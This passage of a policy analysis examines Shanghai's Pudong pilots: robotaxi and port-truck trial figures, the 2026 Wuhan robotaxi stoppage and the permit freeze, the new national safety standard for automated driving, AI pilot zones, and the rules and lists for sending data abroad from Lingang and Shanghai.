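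Han expected the city to have 5,000 km of open roads by 2027. Shanghai passed that figure in 2025, but the city's January 2026 action plan again set it as the target for 2027. The plan also has a far more demanding target, which is for highly automated vehicles to carry more than six million passengers by 2027. That is about nine times the combined number of taxi orders and smart-bus trips in the 2025 report.

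Company figures are newer but just as hard to assign to Pudong. SAIC's robotaxi service had completed more than 350,000 orders and 4 million km by July 2026, according to *SAIC Mobility starts purpose-built Robotaxi project, targets 2027 debut* (Monika, 2026). These totals start in 2021, when the service began with staff in the cars, and the company has also held a permit in the nearby city of Suzhou. SAIC plans to show a purpose-built robotaxi in 2027, with Shanghai as its first market. The start-up Momenta will supply the driving system, according to *Momenta获深圳L4级Robotaxi道路测试许可* (新浪汽车, 2026).

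Pony.ai said in August 2025 that it hoped to have more than 100 cars in Shanghai by the end of that year. The city's 13 consortia had 192 commercial vehicles in total, some of them probably trucks, so Pony.ai's cars would have made up more than half the fleet. Its newer goal of 3,500 vehicles is company-wide. Apollo Go had hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen cities by April 2026, but the five cars it had at the Jinqiao launch are a better guide to its scale in Pudong.

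### The port trucks

The working group gives more detail on freight, separating the distances by who was in the cab. Automated trucks carry containers to and from Yangshan, the island port connected to Lingang by a long bridge. By the end of 2025, they had driven more than 800,000 km and moved over 636,000 standard containers. They had covered 40,000 km with the driver's seat empty and just over 5,200 km with nobody on board.

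People were in the trucks for more than 99% of the distance. The 5,200 km may be a technical advance, because the trucks are heavy and the route is difficult, but one robotaxi must drive about as far in free passenger trials before it may charge fares. At Luojing, a port in the north of the city, 90 unmanned carriers drove 2.6 million km in 2025 alone. They move containers within the port area, alongside cranes and manned vehicles but away from general traffic.

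### The Wuhan stoppage and the permit freeze

On 31 March 2026 more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. Local police thought a system fault was the likely cause. The industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot programmes and told them to review their own operations. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that China then stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, so companies could not add cars, start test projects or enter new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and the ministries did not reply to questions.

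Pudong's rules are not well suited to this kind of failure, because they mostly apply to cars individually and require a car in trouble to enter a safe state, which often means stopping. A hundred stopped cars can jam traffic across a city even if none of them hits anything. Assigning a remote employee to each car would help only if the connection still worked and the cars still responded.

Pony.ai said that its Shanghai service was running normally, but this statement covered existing cars, not new permits. By July some cities had started issuing permits again, including Shenzhen, where Momenta received one of the first, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. On 30 November Pony.ai announced that it had permission to test in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. It is unclear whether Pudong issued or refused any permits after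 April.

If the freeze was as broad as Bloomberg's sources said, central ministries were able to stop officials in Pudong and Lingang from confirming new self-declarations without any change to the regulation. Local officials have considerable discretion over confirmations, so they could probably comply without breaking the law. The special power gave companies in Pudong a firmer legal basis than companies in other cities had, but under so broad a freeze it would not have let them put more cars on the road that spring.

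### New rules from the city and from Beijing

Pan reported in August 2026 that Shanghai had recently issued its revised testing measures, with stricter management and technical requirements. The consultation draft gives a fair idea of the city's approach, though the final text may differ. Under the draft, a company would have to stop its trial and report to the city within 24 hours if an airbag opened, someone was hurt or the incident caused "social impact" (社会影响). It would have five days to send an analysis. The "social impact" condition is broad enough to cover a stoppage like Wuhan's, even if nobody was injured.

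The draft would also require new inspections and driving tests when a company made major changes to its software, key parts or operating conditions. Highly automated cars that use AI algorithms would have to be assessed for AI safety risks before trial carriage. In some cases, the city could shorten the process for companies that had already qualified elsewhere in China.

The draft is milder than Pudong's regulation on ordinary traffic offences. The city would first order the company to fix the problem, and would suspend the trial only if the company refused or failed to do so. In Pudong, three minor offences by one car are enough for a suspension. A company could therefore face different consequences for the same offence inside and outside the district.

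The larger change came at the national level on 30 July 2026, when regulators approved GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles but not to automated parking, according to Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*. TechNode reports that it also covers remote assistance and replaces a recommended standard from 2024.

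The standard requires a "safety file" (安全档案), which Pan describes as a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. The company begins with the claim that its system poses no uncontrollable safety risk. It breaks this claim into arguments about sources of danger, such as faulty parts, situations that the software handles badly even when nothing is broken, and cyberattacks. Each argument must be supported by results from simulation, closed courses and public roads, and someone else must be able to trace and check those results.

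To show that its car stays safe when a camera fails, a company might argue that other sensors cover the same view and that the car pulls over if they cannot. It could support this with simulated failures and track tests in which engineers switch the camera off. Millions of uneventful kilometres would add little evidence, because the camera may never have failed during them. The company must also update the file when it enlarges its fleet, enters a new area or changes its software.

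This partly fixes the main weakness of Pudong's thresholds, which let a robotaxi charge fares after only several thousand kilometres. Momenta told Pan that highly automated driving at scale needs at least 100 billion km of driving data, and that even this would not prove safety. Momenta has an interest in this argument because it produces safety evidence with its own simulation platform, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Pony.ai similarly said that the industry has plenty of road data but lacks the engineering methods to turn it into a safety argument.

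The standard could also help with full commercial operation, the fourth stage, which Shanghai could not open by itself. Yuan Shuai, an industry commentator whom Pan interviewed, expects cars that pass the national tests to meet the basic condition for approval and face fewer repeat checks from city to city. If he is right, Pudong and the rest of the country will have a clearer route to that stage in 2027.

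The question of who counts as the driver of an empty car belongs in the Road Traffic Safety Law, not in a vehicle standard. The Ministry of Public Security included an article on automated driving in a 2021 draft revision of the law. A completed revision along those lines would probably give every city some of the rules that Shanghai had to pass for Pudong.

### Operators, taxi drivers and the missing safety figures

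Pony.ai told Pan that Pudong's legislation gave it legal protection for early trials and that Shanghai offered companies a high degree of certainty. It also wanted larger operating areas, continuous travel between them, and local rules that fit the new national standard. The working group had already reported a system of "one application, access across the city" (一次申请，全市通行) for tests and trials, but Pony.ai's request for continuous travel suggests that a company whose application is accepted throughout Shanghai may still be unable to drive passengers across the city. Shanghai's five-year plan for emerging industries, issued in August 2026, again promises links between transport hubs and industrial parks.

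Companies have good reason to praise the officials who license them, so where they make money may be better evidence than their praise. Pan reports that Pony.ai earns an operating profit per car in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Of the two cities, only Shenzhen can depart from national law, so the size of the service area and the number of cars probably matter more at this point than the legal rank of the local rule.

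Taxi drivers have more to lose. Shi Deming, a manager at Jin Jiang's taxi business, accepts that driverless cars may affect drivers for a time, but expects new jobs in remote monitoring. That could be true if each car needs one employee, though the companies plainly hope to need fewer. A draft taxi regulation that Shanghai published for comment in October 2026 would promote self-driving technology in taxis and keep a cap on the number of taxis in the city. If robotaxis count towards the cap, each new one could replace a car with a driver. If they do not, the cap will limit competition among drivers but will not protect them from robotaxis.

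Public claims about safety are favourable but short on detail. Shi told China Daily that automated vehicles have a relatively low accident rate and cheaper insurance than ordinary cars, but gave no numbers. SAIC describes its 4 million km as safe but does not define "safe". The working group reports no accidents in 45,000 km and no complaints from 26,500 passengers on an automated bus line in Fengxian, a district south of the centre, but gives no accident figures for robotaxis. A fair comparison with human drivers would need crashes per kilometre, with separate figures for cars that had staff on board. The city should be able to produce these figures, since the cars send it data in real time and companies must report accidents in writing within 24 hours.

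## AI industry and data-export pilots in Zhangjiang and Lingang

Pudong has a specific regulation for driverless cars, but its AI industry and data-export pilots mostly rely on simpler tools, such as designations from a ministry and lists that officials draw up and revise.

### The 2019 zone and Zhangjiang AI Island

In May 2019 the industry ministry approved China's first pilot zone for AI innovation and application (人工智能创新应用先导区), in Pudong. According to Xinhua's *Shanghai building China's first pilot zone for AI application* (2019), the zone's three tasks were to build a cluster of AI companies, promote the use of AI and support innovation. It would also open test fields in areas such as manufacturing and medicine. China Services Info's *Pudong to build AI pilot area* (2019) also lists work on infrastructure, technical standards and trade in intellectual property.

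None of these tasks involved an exemption from national law, and the ministry could not have granted one by awarding a title. The zone could offer companies access, such as by helping one find a hospital willing to try its software for reading scans, but the company would still need the drug regulator's approval to sell that software as a medical device. The ministry later gave the same title to other cities, including Shenzhen, Beijing and Hangzhou.

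The science ministry had a scheme with a very similar name, a national pilot area for "new-generation AI". The science minister, Wang Zhigang, attended its launch in Shanghai on 25 May 2019, according to Shanghai Municipal Information Office's *Shanghai National Pilot Area for the Innovative Development of New-generation AI Launched* (2019). Because the two national titles arrived in the same week, later growth is hard to attribute to either.

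Under an August 2019 plan, Shanghai would pay 30% of the investment in key AI projects, up to 20 million yuan each, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai unveils plan to promote AI industry* (2019). Projects would reach that cap at an investment of about 67 million yuan. The city also set up an AI investment fund with an initial target of 10 billion yuan. Both the subsidy and the fund were for all of Shanghai, not just Pudong.

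Pudong's best-known AI cluster is in Zhangjiang, its science and technology district. Microsoft and IBM set up operations on Zhangjiang AI Island (张江人工智能岛), a business park that Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission (上海市经济信息化委) calls a national landmark for the industry. In December 2020 the commission named the island one of the city's first four AI demonstration sites, along with a school group, a hospital and a neighbourhood in Changning District. It asked the four sites to open up to more AI technology and encouraged district governments to fund them. Zhangjiang has since added a hub for companies that develop AI models (模力社区).

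It is unclear how much the 2019 zone achieved. In its review of 2016–2020, the commission counted 17 city-level AI innovation centres and 58 "application scenarios" (places or tasks in which companies could try their products). These figures cover the whole city, and the commission also praised clusters in Xuhui and Minhang, outside Pudong.

Shanghai has passed its AI and data laws as ordinary city regulations, which cannot depart from national law. Its 2022 regulation on promoting the AI industry has applied in every district since that October. It provides for compliance reviews of high-risk AI products and for a list of minor violations that officials will not punish. Shanghai's Data Regulation (上海市数据条例), passed in November 2021, has a chapter on data reform in Pudong. The legislature had held the special power for five months by then but did not use it for that chapter.

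In July 2023, Shanghai published a draft regulation on data trading under its power to legislate for Pudong, but this was not among the four Pudong regulations of 2024. Of those four, the one on blockchain certificates was the closest in subject.

### Three routes for sending data abroad

China's data-export rules depend heavily on the term "important data". Lingang's data classification measures (数据跨境流动分类分级管理办法, 2024) define it as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or destroyed. Data that affects only one company or person does not usually count.

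A company that wants to export important data must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The same applies if, in a calendar year, it sends abroad the personal information of at least a million people, or the sensitive personal information, such as bank details, of at least 10,000.

A company can use one of two lighter routes if it exports ordinary personal information on at least 100,000 but fewer than a million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000. It can sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it with the regulator, or obtain certification from an approved body. It needs neither if it exports information on fewer than 100,000 people and none of it is sensitive.

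Before 2024 the rules were stricter, and companies often could not tell what the rules covered. CarSifu's *Shanghai eases data-export curbs sought by Tesla, other firms* describes indefinite delays under the 2022 assessment rules. The CAC relaxed the system on 22 March 2024 with new provisions, and Article 6 let free trade zones write negative lists of the data that still needs one of the three procedures. According to Wang Yuwei and Yan Qian's *“适时、适度、适配”* (2025), a zone must get its list approved by its province's cybersecurity committee and then file it with the CAC and the national data administration.

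### Lingang's general data lists

Lingang had started six weeks earlier. In November 2023 the State Council issued a plan that supported the Shanghai free trade zone in finding easier ways to send data abroad, according to Zhu and Liu in *China: Shanghai Pilot Free Trade Zone's Lingang New Area*. Lingang's administration responded with its classification measures, which took effect on 8 February 2024.

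The measures sort data into three levels. Core data, the most sensitive, may not leave China. Important data goes through the CAC's assessment, for which companies can apply at a service centre in Lingang. Everything else is general data. The administration lists some types of general data by business scenario, and companies may export these after registering with it.

Lingang released its first three data-export whitelists in May 2024 for a one-year trial. They covered 64 data types in 11 scenarios (Huld, *Shanghai Lingang New Area Releases Whitelists for Data Export*), with 23 types for connected vehicles, 30 for biomedicine and 11 for mutual funds. The vehicle list covered cross-border manufacturing, research and development tests, after-sales service and the international used-car trade (Qian 2024, *Shanghai’s Lingang Issues China's First Cross-Border Data Transfer List*). To use the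 list, a company had to be registered in the zone and could not be an operator of critical information infrastructure (Mok 2024, *Lingang Special Area of the China (Shanghai) Pilot Free Trade Zone*).

These lists changed less than the publicity suggested, because they clarified national rules rather than departing from them. As Huld points out, the national limits on personal information still applied, so Lingang was no more lenient on that than the rest of China. Non-personal data that was not "important" already needed no assessment. Companies gained an official answer on whether their data needed one, which was useful when a wrong guess could break the law.

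The arrangement was also fragile, because a general list would lapse automatically if the authorities issued a catalogue of important data for the same field, and any new national rule would override the measures. The administration could suspend a company's data exports at once if it broke its commitments. The measures expired on 7 February 2025, three months before the lists' trial year ended.

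### A brake fault, from Lingang to head office

Suppose a foreign-owned carmaker in Lingang receives complaints about its brakes, and engineers at the parent company want the repair records and some test-drive footage. In 2024 the carmaker would have checked which of this data appeared on the vehicle list under after-sales service or testing. It would have limited the export to what the engineers needed and registered it with Lingang's administration.

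Four conditions on the list would have limited what the carmaker sent and how. Images could not contain faces or number plates. Vehicle identification numbers (VINs) could not allow the recipient to identify a person, even indirectly. The cars could not send data directly to a foreign server, so the carmaker had to gather it in China first. The carmaker could send only data that the scenario strictly required.

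From February 2026, the carmaker would instead start with national guidelines from the industry ministry, the CAC and six other agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* translates most of the text. *行稳致远*, by Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, analyses the guidelines' 29 rules for recognising important data. The main rules apply to the brake fault as follows.

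| Data | When it needs a security assessment |
|---|---|
| Part numbers and fault codes | Normally never, if they reveal nothing personal or important |
| VINs | When, combined with other exports, they can identify at least a million people in a year |
| Road footage with faces or plates | When a face measures at least 32 pixels, or a plate at least 16, on its shortest side |
| Road footage with faces and plates blurred | When it shows a sensitive site, exceeds 2,000 hours or 10 million images, or comes from more than 100,000 cars |
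| Routes and precise locations | When they reveal a sensitive site or come from more than 100,000 cars |

Sensitive sites include military zones as well as government and Party offices at county level and above. A carmaker may therefore need an assessment to export even a single clip of such a site.

The repair records should be fairly easy to export. If they include customers' names, the carmaker counts those customers towards the yearly limits on personal information. The footage is much harder to export. Twenty test cars that each record for five hours a day would reach 2,000 hours in 20 days, and beyond that total, blurring every face would not help. The rule also covers data that a company generates from the footage, such as simulated scenes.

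To export the footage, the carmaker would identify its important data, file a catalogue of it with the local industry regulator, assess the risks itself and apply to the CAC through its Chinese company. If the files contained coordinates or laser scans that counted as mapping data, the carmaker would first need separate approval or a map review. Duan and colleagues note that companies seldom export mapping data this way, because licensed firms generally have to handle it and usually do so within China.

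The guidelines forbid splitting data into smaller batches to avoid an assessment, and they count data as exported if someone abroad can open it on a Chinese server. The carmaker would therefore probably do best to analyse the footage in China and send only the findings abroad. If the fault led to a recall, though, the carmaker could export the source code for the software fix without an assessment once it had filed the update with the market regulator.

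Qian quotes an industry professional who thought Lingang's list would help Tesla, whose Shanghai factory is in the zone, develop its driver-assistance system. That seems too hopeful, because training such a system takes large amounts of road footage, the kind of data the rules restrict most.

Article 25 of Pudong's driverless vehicle regulation requires companies to keep important data in mainland China, and the regulation does not loosen the national rules on exporting it. A robotaxi fleet that films the street all day will soon collect a large amount of this data.

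### From Lingang's lists to Shanghai's

On 8 February 2025, the day after Lingang's measures expired, Shanghai published its first negative list (负面清单（2024版）). It covered reinsurance, international shipping, and a retail category that included restaurants and hotels. Wang and Yan count six scenarios and 84 data items in it. A company could use the list only if it was registered in the free trade zone or Lingang and exported its data from there.

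The 2025 edition of the negative list (负面清单（2025版）) added weather data and opened the list to companies throughout Shanghai, under a national programme for opening up service industries. A hotel group in Pudong therefore no longer has an advantage under the list over one elsewhere in the city.

Unlike Lingang's general lists, the negative list relaxes the national procedures. The table shows the difference for certain details that shops, restaurants and hotels hold about their members. The sensitive details include passwords and the last four digits of credit card numbers.

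| People whose data goes abroad in a year | National rule | Shanghai's list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, 100,000 to under 1 million | Contract or certification | No procedure |
| Ordinary data, 1 million to under 10 million | Security assessment | Contract or certification |
| Sensitive data, under 10,000 | Contract or certification | No procedure |
| Sensitive data, 10,000 to under 100,000 | Security assessment | No procedure |
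| Sensitive data, 100,000 to under 1 million | Security assessment | Contract or certification |

A hotel group that sends the passwords of 50,000 members to its foreign parent would thus go from the strictest procedure to none. This is a larger concession than anything in Lingang's 2024 lists. Its legal basis is Article 6 of the CAC's provisions, which any free trade zone in China can use. Shanghai did not need its power to make regulations for Pudong, and neither the city's rules on the list nor Lingang's earlier measures cite a Pudong regulation.

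Article 6 requires approval by the city's cybersecurity committee, followed by filing with the central government. According to the city's official answers to reporters (答记者问, 2025), the national body that coordinates data security also approved the first list, which Article 6 does not require.

Neither edition has a section on vehicles, although Lingang had China's first vehicle list. Shanghai could fill this gap under its current rules (数据出境负面清单管理办法), which date from 2026 and allow the city to follow negative lists published by other free trade zones. Duan and colleagues report that Beijing, Tianjin, Chongqing and Fujian all have lists that cover vehicles.

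A Lingang carmaker might therefore rely on Beijing's 2025 list for some data, but the list would not help with the footage from the brake tests. It still requires an assessment for precise coordinates and street images of sensitive areas, and for video that shows faces, number plates or road signs.

To use a negative list, a company applies to its district, which gives a first opinion on whether the list fits the data. The city's internet office and data bureau then review the case and may call in an industry regulator or outside experts. The rules set no deadline for an answer, although delay was one of the main complaints about the old system. It is unclear how many companies have used either Lingang's lists or Shanghai's. The city should soon know, because each district must now report every year on the companies that export data under the list.

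### Complaints about "important data"

The first complaint about Lingang's lists was that they were narrow. Huld compared them with the negative list just published by the port city of Tianjin, which let companies export any data it did not mention. Lingang allowed a simplified procedure only for the data on its lists, and companies still had to apply to use it. Lingang's administration said that it would add more fields, including shipping and reinsurance, and publish negative lists when conditions allowed. Nine months later, Shanghai's first negative list covered both shipping and reinsurance.

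The second complaint is about the definition of "important data". According to Geopolitechs, European officials say it is so vague that companies struggle to send even non-personal data to their headquarters. Duan and colleagues similarly criticize the older vehicle rules, under which companies often could not legally export fairly harmless data even when they had good reasons to.

The government responded with the 2026 guidelines. Officials told China Electronics News (2026) that they wanted to make vehicle data easier to export by spelling out how to recognise important data. The numerical limits help because an engineer can count hours of footage or measure a face in pixels. But in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, Huld expects foreign carmakers to face a costly process because much of the data they handle will count as important. Huld's publisher belongs to a firm that advises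 companies on such matters, but the calculation for the 20 test cars supports the point.

The rules are still vague in places. Under one, design documents and source code count as important data if they might affect national technological security or the industry's competitiveness. Duan and colleagues find no list or numerical threshold for deciding when this applies, and advise companies to argue each case or ask the regulator.

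Shanghai's 2026 rules include a reference table of important data, which lists AI training data and source code that "may affect" national security or the public interest but gives no threshold for either. Carmakers can use the national guidelines, which take priority over the table, but a company in Zhangjiang that builds language models has no comparable guide. Shanghai's negative list covers AI only in its section on weather. Under that section, a company needs an assessment to export a training set built from restricted weather data, but not to export the weather model or its forecasts.
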